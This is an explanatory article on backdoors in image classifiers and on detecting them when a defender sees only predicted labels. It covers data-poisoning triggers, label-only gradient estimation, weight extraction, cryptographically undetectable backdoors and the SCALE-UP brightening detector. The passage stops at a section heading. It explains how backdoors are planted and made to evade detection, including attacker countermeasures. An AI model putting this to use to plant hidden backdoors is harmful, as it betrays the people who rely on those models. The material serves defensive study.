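# Detecting backdoors in a model that returns only its predicted class

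## Backdoors and the defender who sees only the predicted class

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns it to one class from a fixed list, such as "bird", "truck" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and training adjusts their numerical weights until they give the right label on a large set of labelled examples. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in such a model and that stays hidden until an input carries a trigger, the pattern or transformation that activates it. The backdoored model classifies clean inputs, which lack the trigger, much as a model without the backdoor would, but it gives triggered inputs the target label, a class the attacker chose in advance.

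Few organisations build a model entirely by themselves. They pay someone else to train it, download a finished network, or gather training data from strangers, and each of these gives an attacker an opportunity to plant a backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies a buyer who outsources the training and accepts the network only if it does well on images the buyer kept back. This test is nearly useless against a backdoor because the buyer's images don't contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues ran 90 versions of the attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, and the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor.

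The buyer in that story owns the network and can look inside it. Many users can only send a picture to a service or a device and get back the name of a class. To detect a backdoor attack, they have to work out from class names alone whether an input contains a trigger or the model has a backdoor.

### Planting a backdoor with 75 images

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced the basic attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. Suppose the target label is "bird". The attacker picks 75 training images at random, mostly of other classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, and overwrites a 3×3 block of pixels in one corner of each with a black-and-white pattern. The attacker then labels all 75 "bird" and returns them to the training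 set, and the victim trains a network on the whole set as usual. Turner and colleagues found that these 75 images, 0.15 per cent of the data, were enough to create a very effective backdoor.

The attack works because the network can't use the features of a frog to predict the false label "bird". The corner pattern is the one thing all the relabelled images share, so the network reduces its error by learning that the pattern means "bird". Turner and colleagues checked this by stamping the pattern only onto images that already belonged to the target class, so that no label was false. The attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class stamped, it passed a 50 per cent success rate for only one of the ten classes. The network could recognise those images from their content, so learning the pattern did little to reduce its error.

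In symbols, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, set out for the general case, a backdoored classifier $f$ satisfies

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(B(x)) = c(y)$$

for a clean image $x$ with true class $y$. The function $B$ adds the trigger and $c$ gives the class the attacker wants. In the bird example $c$ is constant, an arrangement that researchers call all-to-one. In an all-to-all attack, $c$ shifts every class to the next one on the list.

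Someone with the training data has a fair chance of noticing the poisoned images, because a frog labelled "bird" looks wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images by how well each image fitted its label. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits. A defender who can only query the finished model cannot inspect the training images.

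### Trigger types

The corner pattern is a fixed patch, the simplest kind of trigger. Researchers often call any attack of this kind "BadNets", after the paper by Gu and colleagues, who used patches as small as a single bright pixel. Later attackers made triggers harder for people and detectors to notice.

A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a second picture $k$ (a cartoon cat, or random noise) into the original $x$ at a ratio $\alpha$, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. In a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 images, 115 poisoned images could raise the attack's success rate above 80 per cent. The attacker can keep $\alpha$ low in the training data, which a person might inspect, and raise it when using the backdoor.

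Clean-label attacks leave every label correct. As the failed experiment above shows, stamping correctly labelled images is not enough, so Turner and colleagues first distorted each image slightly. A person would still call it a bird, but a network would find it hard to classify and have to rely on the trigger. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), attacks of this type need a larger share of poisoned data than attacks that change labels, and still succeed less often.

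Nguyen and Tran's attack, WaNet, uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger instead of an added pattern. They draw random displacements on a coarse 4×4 grid, smooth them out to cover the image, and apply the same warp every time. Networks trained with plain poisoning reacted to pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself, so Nguyen and Tran added training images with other, random warps and kept their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 94.15 per cent of clean images correctly and assigned 99.55 per cent of triggered images to the target label. It also correctly classified 93.55 per cent of images with a different warp. The attacker must control the training, which requires more access than slipping some images into a dataset.

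Sample-specific triggers differ from one image to the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, trained an encoder network to hide a short string in an image as faint noise. The string can stay the same, but the noise that carries it depends on the image. A classifier trained on such images learns to connect the hidden string with the target label. The attacker only has to poison training data, though in these experiments that meant a tenth of the training set. The attack is called SSBA in the paper and ISSBA in its code repository, and both names are in use. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) applies the same idea to models inside phone apps.

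Li and colleagues argued that the mainstream defences of their day all assumed, without saying so, that every triggered image carries the same trigger. Good results against patches are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch warps or hidden strings, and its score means little unless the attack is named.

### What the defender can see

A classifier computes a probability for each class and reports the class with the highest probability. The defender's level of access is how much of this information they can see. A photograph from Gu and colleagues illustrates the difference between levels. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and ran the picture through a traffic-sign network with a backdoor triggered by yellow squares.

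With hard-label access the defender can query the model and sees only the predicted class. For this picture the answer is "speed limit".

With score access, the defender also sees a probability, a confidence or a logit (the raw number from which the network computes the probability). For example, the model might return "speed limit, 95 per cent", possibly with the smaller probabilities for the other classes.

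With white-box access the defender can read the weights and the internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Gu and colleagues looked at these in a sister network, one they had trained to send triggered signs to a random wrong class. They averaged the activations of a late layer over clean pictures and then over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was there. (They had triggered pictures to compare, of course, which a defender usually lacks.)

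The gap between the first two levels, hard-label access and score access, is larger than it may look. Suppose somebody tears the Post-it note in half and the network's confidence in "speed limit" drops from 95 to 60 per cent. A defender with score access sees the drop at once and can follow it step by step towards whatever causes it. Under hard-label access, the defender still sees only "speed limit". That label changes only when another class gets the highest score, which happens when the picture crosses the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

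*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) named the task of finding backdoors from the predicted class alone "black-box hard-label backdoor detection". The term "hard-label" is needed because some detectors called "black-box" require probabilities, while others require only the class.

Guo and colleagues say that defenders of models on embedded hardware or remote cloud servers can access neither the weights nor the confidence scores. They assume this and do not measure how common it is. A face-recognition door lock is one plausible case. In the face-recognition tests by Chen and colleagues, a prediction counted only if its probability exceeded 0.85, and otherwise the result was "not sure". A lock built on such a system would use the probability internally and then discard it, so the person outside would learn only whether the door opened.

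One clash of terms can mislead a reader here. Hard-label detectors also go by the name "label-only", meaning that the defender sees only the label the model returns. A "label-only backdoor" is something else: an attack that changes training labels and leaves every image alone. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study one such attack, FLIP, in which flipping 3 per cent of CIFAR-10's training labels makes a network send 99.7 per cent of triggered images from the chosen source class to the attacker's class. Their defender has the whole training set and decides which examples to delete before training starts. That is nearly the reverse of having a finished model and no data. (It is also the reverse of a clean-label attack, which alters images and leaves the labels correct.)

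### One input or the whole model

Input-level detection checks whether a given input carries a trigger. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) compare this to a firewall, since the detector screens each request to the model and blocks suspicious ones. Their method, *SCALE-UP*, tests an image by brightening it. Model-level detection checks whether the model itself contains a backdoor, usually without access to any triggered input. AEVA is a model-level method that also tries to identify the target label.

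Model-level detection is harder than input-level detection. During an attack, an input-level detector receives an image containing the trigger and only has to detect that the model responds to it unusually. A model-level detector has to infer from clean images that some trigger exists, out of an enormous number of possible ones. Its verdict is more useful, however, because it covers inputs nobody has sent yet. An input-level detector that has passed a thousand clean images establishes nothing about the next one. Screening inputs also leaves the backdoor in the model and doesn't show the defender what the trigger looks like, as Guo and colleagues concede about SCALE-UP.

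Besides querying the model, a defender may be able to use clean images or a trusted copy of it. Clean images show the defender how the model normally behaves on each class. One version of SCALE-UP needs only the suspect image, while a second uses 100 clean images per class. Guo and colleagues assume 40 clean images per class for AEVA. The total grows with the number of classes. At 100 per class, a ten-class problem takes 1,000 trusted images and a 200-class problem takes 20,000. A trusted copy of the model would be more valuable than clean images. For example, a developer who sends a network to a contractor for compression might still have the original. The developer can then give the same image to both versions and look for disagreements, even if each returns only a class.

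### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Images that belong to the target class are excluded, because the model should give them that label even without the trigger. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so with "bird" as the target there are 9,000 images to trigger. If the model labels 8,550 of them "bird", the attack success rate is 95 per cent.

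The success rate for a model without a backdoor is above zero because such models also make mistakes. Dey and Islam measured this rate for single pairs of classes. A network trained on correct labels classified 0.1 per cent of trucks with the trigger as "deer", but 6.1 per cent of dogs with the trigger as "cat". A success rate of 6 per cent would therefore be suspicious for trucks classified as deer, but not for dogs classified as cats.

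Detectors need measures of their own. Most of them give each case a suspicion score, and the defender flags everything above some threshold. Take seven images, three triggered and four clean, with these scores:

| | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Triggered images | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Clean images | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three triggered images and also flags one of the four clean images, which scores 0.6, so the false positive rate is 25 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm and still catches two triggered images. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but still flags the same clean image.

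AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random triggered image scores higher than a random clean one. The table has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The triggered images at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all four clean ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 11/12, about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1. Tied pairs count as half, and they are common under hard-label access, where the score is often just the number of altered copies of an image that kept their class. For model-level detection, AUROC is calculated the same way, with backdoored and clean models in place of images.

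A defender cannot tell from a high AUROC how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold. The detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.92, but it must flag a quarter of the clean images to catch every triggered one.

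## What theory says predicted classes can and cannot reveal

A defender learns very little from a single predicted class, but can learn a lot from many by choosing the inputs. With enough queries, the defender can work out how close an image lies to the decision boundary, which way the boundary faces and, for some small networks, nearly all the weights. But cryptographers have designed backdoors that no feasible number of queries can reveal.

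### Averaging labels over noisy copies

Most classifiers return the same label every time they receive the same image, so repeating a query adds nothing. The defender can instead add fresh random noise before each query and count how many noisy copies keep the original label. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy keeps it. The share among $n$ copies estimates $p$ with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of

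$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If $p = 0.9$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/10} \approx 0.095$ for 10 copies and $\sqrt{0.09/100} = 0.03$ for 100. Ten times as many queries make the estimate about three times as precise.

Suppose a backdoored network labels a stop sign "speed limit" because of a Post-it note. A defender can turn this yes-or-no answer into a graded one by measuring how often noisy copies of the picture keep that label. Suppose 90 per cent keep it when the note is whole and 70 per cent when half of it is gone, a difference of 0.2. With 10 copies of each picture, the standard error of the difference is about 0.17, so the defender could easily miss it. With 100 copies of each, or 200 queries in total, the standard error is about 0.055, and the difference is clear.

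The formula gives a misleading error of zero when every copy keeps the label. With ten copies, all ten will keep the label 35 per cent of the time even if $p$ is only 0.9.

This graded value depends on the distance to the decision boundary and is not the model's hidden confidence. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the boundary is flat at a distance $r$, then $p = \Phi(r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $p$ of 0.9 puts the boundary $1.28\sigma$ away, and a $p$ of 0.7 puts it $0.52\sigma$ away. A network can assign 95 per cent confidence to an image very near the boundary if its scores change steeply there.

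### Estimating the gradient at the boundary

Averaging shows how near the boundary is but not which change to the image would cross it soonest. A defender with white-box access would compute the gradient, the direction in which a score rises fastest. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to estimate this direction from labels. They developed the estimator to make adversarial examples, images altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction, and AEVA later used it to look for backdoors.

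Let $F_c(x)$ be the probability that the model gives class $c$, and let $t$ be the class of interest. The margin

$$S(x) = F_t(x) - \max_{c \neq t} F_c(x)$$

is positive when the model predicts $t$ and zero on the boundary. A hard-label defender sees only its sign, $\phi(x) = +1$ or $-1$. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Find a point on the boundary. Take one image that the model labels $t$ and one that it labels otherwise, and query the blend halfway between them. Keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat. At the precision that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright chose, a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers, needs 18 queries.
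2. From the boundary point $x$, draw $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1 and query the model at $x + \delta u_b$ for each of them, where $\delta$ is a small step.
3. Average the directions, giving each a plus sign if the model predicted $t$ and a minus sign if it did not:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

Their theorem bounds the angle between the expected value of this average and the true gradient $\nabla S(x)$:

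$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g], \nabla S(x)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\lVert\nabla S(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes from point to point, so it measures curvature. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the cosine approaches 1, so the expected direction approaches the true one. Because $d$ appears in the numerator, larger images need smaller steps, so the algorithm sets $\delta$ in proportion to $1/d$.

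A case with two inputs and a straight boundary shows why this works. Let $S(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, and start at the boundary point $(1, 0.5)$. The true gradient is $(3, 4)$, which points along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Steps of 0.1 to the right and upwards give $S = 0.3$ and $0.4$, so both get a plus sign. Steps to the left and downwards get a minus sign. The average is

$$\tfrac14\big[(1,0) + (0,1) - (-1,0) - (0,-1)\big] = (0.5,\, 0.5).$$

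This estimate points 45 degrees above the horizontal, while the true gradient points 53 degrees above it. The error arises because the labels don't show that the upward step raised $S$ more than the rightward step did.

Random directions remove this error on average. Half of all directions lie on the positive side of the boundary, and the minus sign flips the other half onto that side. The estimator therefore averages over a half-circle, and the result points to the middle of the half-circle, which is the direction of the gradient. The expected value is $\frac{2}{\pi}(0.6, 0.8) \approx (0.38, 0.51)$. A straight boundary has $L = 0$, so the theorem also gives a cosine of 1.

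The theorem concerns the expected value of the estimate, so the estimate from any one batch of queries can be far off. For a flat boundary and 3,072 input values, a rough calculation gives a typical cosine of 0.14 between the estimated and true directions when using 100 random directions, and reaching 0.9 takes about 20,000. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright still start with 100 because their algorithm takes many steps and even a poor estimate tends to point the right way.

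In tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of image network, the method searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. The median size of the changes it found was 2.53 after 1,000 queries per image, 0.41 after 5,000 and 0.21 after 20,000. A well-known white-box attack averages 0.33. On ImageNet's larger images, the method had not converged after 25,000 queries.

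The binary search also needs consistent answers, since a single wrong label makes it search the wrong half of the line. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers whose outputs are random.

### Recovering a network's weights from labels

Some cryptographers treat a network as a cipher and its weights as the secret key. They attack networks of ReLU neurons, each of which adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In any region of inputs where no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the network is a linear function and the decision boundary is flat. The boundary bends where a neuron switches, so someone who sees only labels can locate the switching points of individual neurons by following the boundary.

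Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, built an attack on this fact:

1. Find the boundary by binary search and move along it until it bends.
2. Measure the tilt of the flat patches on both sides of the bend. This takes a binary search for nearly every input coordinate.
3. Intersect the two patches. On the intersection, the neuron's weighted sum is zero. One bend leaves one degree of freedom open, and another bend from the same neuron settles it. The result is the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. The scale doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it.
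4. Work out on which side the neuron is on. An active neuron affects later layers, so later neurons tend to switch sooner on that side. The attack compares the distances to the next such bend and takes a majority over many starting points.
5. Compute the outputs of the finished layer, treat them as inputs to the next one and repeat.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack that had to guess each neuron's sign, so the number of combinations doubles with each neuron. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated their method on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. They estimate that guessing the signs there would have taken on the order of $2^{256}$ steps.

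The demonstration used more than labels. To save time, Carlini and colleagues calculated the tilt of the boundary from the weights instead of measuring it with queries. They also skipped the slow step of sorting bends by neuron, and when attacking each layer they assumed perfect knowledge of the layers before it. The experiment supports each part of the method but doesn't show that an outsider could have carried out the whole attack.

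In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that some neurons in trained networks are on for almost every input. These neurons affect the output, but they switch off so rarely that the number of queries an attacker needs to find their bends can grow exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues instead infer these neurons' weights from bends in the next layer, which produces a copy that behaves like the original as long as those neurons stay on.

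The same three researchers ran a complete extraction attack using only predicted labels in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Their method determines the signs from bends already measured, with no extra queries. On a network with five hidden layers, using 50 bends per neuron and noise-free data, it got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the older method. They then extracted four much smaller networks, each with 16 neurons per hidden layer. Two were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

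| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

These networks have only about 14,000 parameters each. Collecting bends took nearly all the queries, roughly 265,000 per bend. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright cite a limit of 1,800 queries a minute for Google's image service in 2019. At that rate, the smaller attacks would take more than five years and the larger ones more than a century.

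Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, that the network has fully connected layers and computes with high precision, and that the attacker can submit any real numbers as input. The last assumption fails for a service that accepts ordinary image files, where each pixel value is one of 256 levels. A binary search can't take steps smaller than one level, so the measured tilts would be far too coarse.

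Researchers have begun work on convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that their copies of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks matched every prediction in their tests, again with a known architecture. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, speed up the sorting of bends and attack LeNet-5, a small digit classifier.

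Hiding scores does not hide a model in principle. For small ReLU networks, the labels contain enough information to rebuild the weights almost exactly. In practice, hiding scores still makes extraction very resource-intensive, and nobody in this line of work has extracted a large modern image classifier from labels.

Even a successful extraction might miss a backdoor. The copies in the table lack the neurons that were on for at most 1 per cent of random inputs, because bends from such neurons are hard to find. Gu and colleagues found neurons in a backdoored network that were active only when the trigger was present. If such a neuron also stays off for random inputs, the extraction would leave it out. The agreement figures wouldn't reveal the omission, because Ito and colleagues measured them on random noise, which contains no trigger. This is an inference from how the extraction works, and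 no one has tested it on a backdoored network.

### Backdoors locked with a digital signature

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors can't feasibly be detected through queries alone. They used digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid one for a new message.

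Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, describe how the construction works. Every input $x$ splits into a message $m$ and a remaining part $z$. The attacker places a signature checker $V$ beside an ordinary classifier $f$, and the combined model is

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's output} & \text{if } V(m, z) \text{ accepts,}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

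To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs $m$ with the secret key and writes the signature into $z$, changing the input only slightly. An ordinary image has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the model treats it exactly as $f$ would.

The proof shows that any successful detector could be used to forge signatures. A procedure that tells $\tilde f$ from $f$ by querying must submit an input with a valid signature, because the two differ only on such inputs. Anyone could run that procedure, check each query with the public key and pick out the forged signature. Detection is therefore infeasible if forgery is. Random guessing doesn't help either. If each guess has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being valid, 106 billion guesses, the number of queries in the largest extraction above, would succeed with a probability of about $2^{-91}$.

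Access to scores doesn't help the defender. On every input without a valid signature, $\tilde f$ returns the output of $f$ itself, so the probabilities, logits, noisy averages and boundary gradients are all identical. Even a defender with a trusted copy of $f$ could compare the two models on billions of images without finding a disagreement.

This is compatible with the extraction results. Carlini and colleagues say that their attack can't recover a neuron that doesn't affect the decision boundary, and that it may fail on a network designed to resist it. The signature checker doesn't affect the boundary anywhere a defender can feasibly look.

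The guarantee holds only if secure signature schemes exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved, and the defender has limited computing power. The attacker must also supply the model or run the service, because slipping images into a training set won't install a signature checker. Finally, the defender must not see the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the checker is easy to find by inspecting the model.

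The theorem rules out only a detector that works from queries alone and catches every possible backdoor. The backdoors that attackers usually plant may still be detectable from queries, because a network that has learned to respond to a corner patch may respond to many similar patches, and a defender may find one of them.

### From the proof to image classifiers

Ngo and colleagues built the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They hide a message, made up of a text chosen by the attacker and the image's true label, and its signature in the least significant bits of pixels at fixed positions. Flipping such a bit changes a brightness value from 200 to 201, for example, which nobody can see. A decoder reads these bits from each image and passes them to the checker. If the signature is valid, the program swaps two of the network's scores so that the class listed just before the true one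 gets the highest score.

The network is unchanged, so its accuracy on clean images stays the same. But the decoder and checker are separate software running next to it. A buyer who receives the whole system could notice them, while a customer who sends images to a remote service could not.

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor that hides from white-box inspection. Eggen and colleagues summarise it. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random weights. Instead of drawing each neuron's weights from the standard Gaussian distribution $\mathcal N(0, I)$, the attacker draws them from

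$$\mathcal N(0,\, I + \theta\nu\nu^\top),$$

which varies slightly more along a secret direction $\nu$. Most entries of $\nu$ are zero. Adding a multiple of $\nu$ to an input triggers the backdoor. Telling the two distributions apart is a version of a statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

Networks with one layer of random weights are poor image classifiers, so Eggen and colleagues adapted the idea to two modern designs, ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer. They look near the output of a trained network for the direction that separates a source class from a target class. They increase the spread of the weights along a sparse version of this direction, and compute a faint pattern that pushes source images along it. The attack changes only the weights of the output layer. The backdoor had a high success rate and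 barely affected clean accuracy. Five defences that require access to the network could not remove it without ruining the model.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that their backdoor is undetectable from the weights. The signature proof does not apply to it either. Changing the output weights can change scores on ordinary inputs, so a defender with a trusted copy of the original model might find images on which the two models disagree. Eggen and colleagues exclude that case by assuming the defender has no clean model. Their trigger is also a continuous push in one direction, which the boundary methods above are at least suited to finding. It is an open question whether labels alone would reveal the backdoor.

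### Judging an image already in hand

The undetectability theorem applies to model-level detection without triggered inputs, where a defender has to find a difference between two models by querying them. Input-level detection is different because the image under inspection may carry the trigger. If it does, the attacker has already supplied the valid signature that the defender could not have forged. Ngo and colleagues make the same exception when they say that nobody *without* triggered samples will notice their backdoor.

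A signature trigger of this kind should be easy to break, because changing a single bit invalidates the signature. This is an inference from the design, and no published experiment cited here tests it. Suppose the defender randomizes the lowest bit of every pixel value and queries the model again. The checker rejects the image, and the model returns the network's own prediction. A stop sign that the model had labelled "speed limit" becomes "stop" after a change too small to see. Clean images rarely change class under such tiny alterations unless they lie very close to the boundary. A fragility test, which flags images whose label flips too easily, should therefore catch the trigger using only labels from a handful of queries, whereas a detector that looks for unusually stable labels would miss it.

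The attacker could respond by adding redundancy. If the defender flips each low bit with a probability of 1 per cent, a 512-bit signature survives intact only 0.6 per cent of the time. If the attacker stores each bit five times and the decoder takes a majority, the signature survives about 99.5 per cent of the time. Five copies fit into a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 low bits. Redundancy doesn't help if the defender randomises all the low bits, because that erases every copy. The attacker would then have to move the signature into larger features of the image, where it is easier to see but survives stronger noise. Noise strong enough to destroy it there would also change the labels of some clean images, so false alarms would rise.

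The implementation by Ngo and colleagues seems to have a second weakness, though this too is an inference. The signed message contains only the attacker's text and the true label, so it does not depend on the rest of the picture. A defender who catches one triggered stop sign could copy its low bits into other pictures of stop signs. If the model's predictions for those pictures also change, the defender has shown that it contains a backdoor without forging a signature. Including a description of the image in the signed message would prevent this copying.

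## Testing an image by brightening it: scaled prediction consistency

Unlike a signature trigger, which fails when a single bit changes, a backdoor learned from poisoned training images often keeps producing the target label after changes that would alter the label of a clean image. SCALE-UP, the input-level detector by Guo and colleagues, tests for this stability by making five brighter copies of the suspect image and counting how many keep the original predicted class. The basic version takes six queries per image.

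Earlier work on physical triggers had suggested that raising a trigger's pixel values doesn't weaken an attack and may strengthen it. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so Guo and colleagues brightened the whole image. They planted BadNets and ISSBA backdoors in ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, multiplied the pixel values of test images by increasing factors, and recorded the average confidence in the class originally predicted. In a network without a backdoor, this confidence fell for both clean and triggered images. In the backdoored networks, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for triggered ones. A defender who sees only the predicted class can't measure confidence, so the detector counts how many brightened copies keep the original label.

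### From one image to a verdict

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) in each of three colour channels. SCALE-UP works as follows:

1. Query the image $x$ and note the predicted class $C(x)$.
2. Multiply every pixel value by 3 and clip the result, which means setting anything above 1 back to 1. Do the same to the original with 5, 7, 9 and 11.
3. Query the five copies.
4. Compute the scaled prediction consistency (SPC), the share of copies that keep the original class:

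$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{n \in \mathcal S} \mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x) = C(x)\}, \qquad \mathcal S = \{3, 5, 7, 9, 11\}.$$

5. Flag the image if its SPC exceeds a threshold $T$.

In a clean photograph of a frog on a leaf, a dark green leaf pixel might have the values (0.1, 0.3, 0.1). Multiplying by 3 gives (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), a brighter green. Multiplying by 5 gives (0.5, 1, 0.5), which is paler because the green channel has reached its maximum of 1 and the other two have not. Multiplying by 11 brings all three channels to 1, so the leaf is white. The frog's pupil, which started at 0.02, has only reached 0.22 and is still dark. The copies with the largest multipliers therefore show the darkest parts of the picture on a white background.

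Now suppose a second copy of the photograph carries the black-and-white corner pattern from the CIFAR-10 attack, with "bird" as the target label, and the model returns these classes:

| Copy | Clean frog | Frog with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | frog | bird |
| × 3 | frog | bird |
| × 5 | cat | bird |
| × 7 | ship | bird |
| × 9 | ship | bird |
| × 11 | ship | ship |
| SPC | 1/5 = 0.2 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

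With a threshold of 0.5, the defender accepts the first image and flags the second. The defender compares the predictions for the brightened copies with the class the model gave the original image, so they don't need to know that either picture shows a frog.

### Six possible scores

With five copies, SPC can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a threshold of 0.65 flags the same images as one of 0.75. Apart from flagging every image or none, the defender has five distinct settings. The strictest flags only images whose five copies all keep the original's predicted class.

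The effect on false alarms can be large. Suppose 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images score as follows:

| SPC | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 400 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Triggered images | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 130 | 750 |

The AUROC is 0.94. If the defender flags only images with an SPC of 1, the detector catches 75 per cent of the triggered images, with a false positive rate of 4 per cent. The next setting catches 88 per cent, with a false positive rate of 10 per cent. A defender who can tolerate a false positive rate of 7 per cent therefore has to use the first setting, and one who can tolerate only 2 per cent can't use the detector.

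A reviewer for the conference that published SCALE-UP objected to the false alarms. The developers accept in their *Rebuttal* that a defender who wants to catch every triggered image will also flag some clean ones, and they let the user choose the threshold.

More multipliers give more possible scores, and Guo and colleagues found that AUROC rose as they extended the set. But the copies aren't independent observations. The first multiplier, 3, brings any pixel value of at least 1/3 to the ceiling. If every value in a picture is that high, all five copies are the same blank white image. The SPC is then 1 if the model puts blank white images in the class it predicted for the original, and 0 otherwise. A network that classifies blank white images as "ship" would give an SPC of 1 to every picture this pale that it classifies as a ship, and adding multipliers above 3 would not change that score.

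### Correcting for differences between classes

Guo and colleagues noticed that clean images of some classes keep their label under brightening more often than others. A single threshold then produces most of its false alarms in those classes. Their second version uses its clean images to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the SPC in each class. It then adjusts the suspect image's SPC using the figures for its predicted class $\hat y$. The paper prints the adjustment as

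$$\mathrm{NSPC}(x) = \mathrm{SPC}(x) - \frac{\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}.$$

The usual way to standardise a score is to subtract the mean first and then divide, which gives $(\mathrm{SPC}(x) - \mu_{\hat y})/\sigma_{\hat y}$. The two formulas can rank images in opposite orders, as these invented figures show:

| Predicted class | Clean mean | Clean deviation | SPC of suspect image | As printed | Usual formula |
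|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Frog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The usual formula rates the truck as more suspicious than the frog, but the printed formula reverses this order. It would score every image predicted as a frog between −1 and 0 and every image predicted as a truck between −3 and −2, so the predicted frogs would always rank as more suspicious, whatever their SPC.

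Guo and colleagues may have seen this problem, because they add that they "automatically balance two terms" to bring the terms' values to the same level, but they don't say how. The phrase also suggests that the problem with the printed formula is more than a misplaced bracket. The README for their code lists one script that extracts SPC scores and another that reproduces the WaNet results, but gives no formula for the adjustment. Anyone reimplementing the second version has to work out the calculation from the scripts.

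Neither formula changes the order of images within one predicted class. In an all-to-one attack, every successful triggered image has the same predicted class, so the adjustment treats them all alike. It can help only by lowering the scores of clean images that the model puts in other classes. If clean images in the target class also stay stable under brightening, the adjustment lowers the scores of the triggered images instead.

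### Why a trigger might survive brightening

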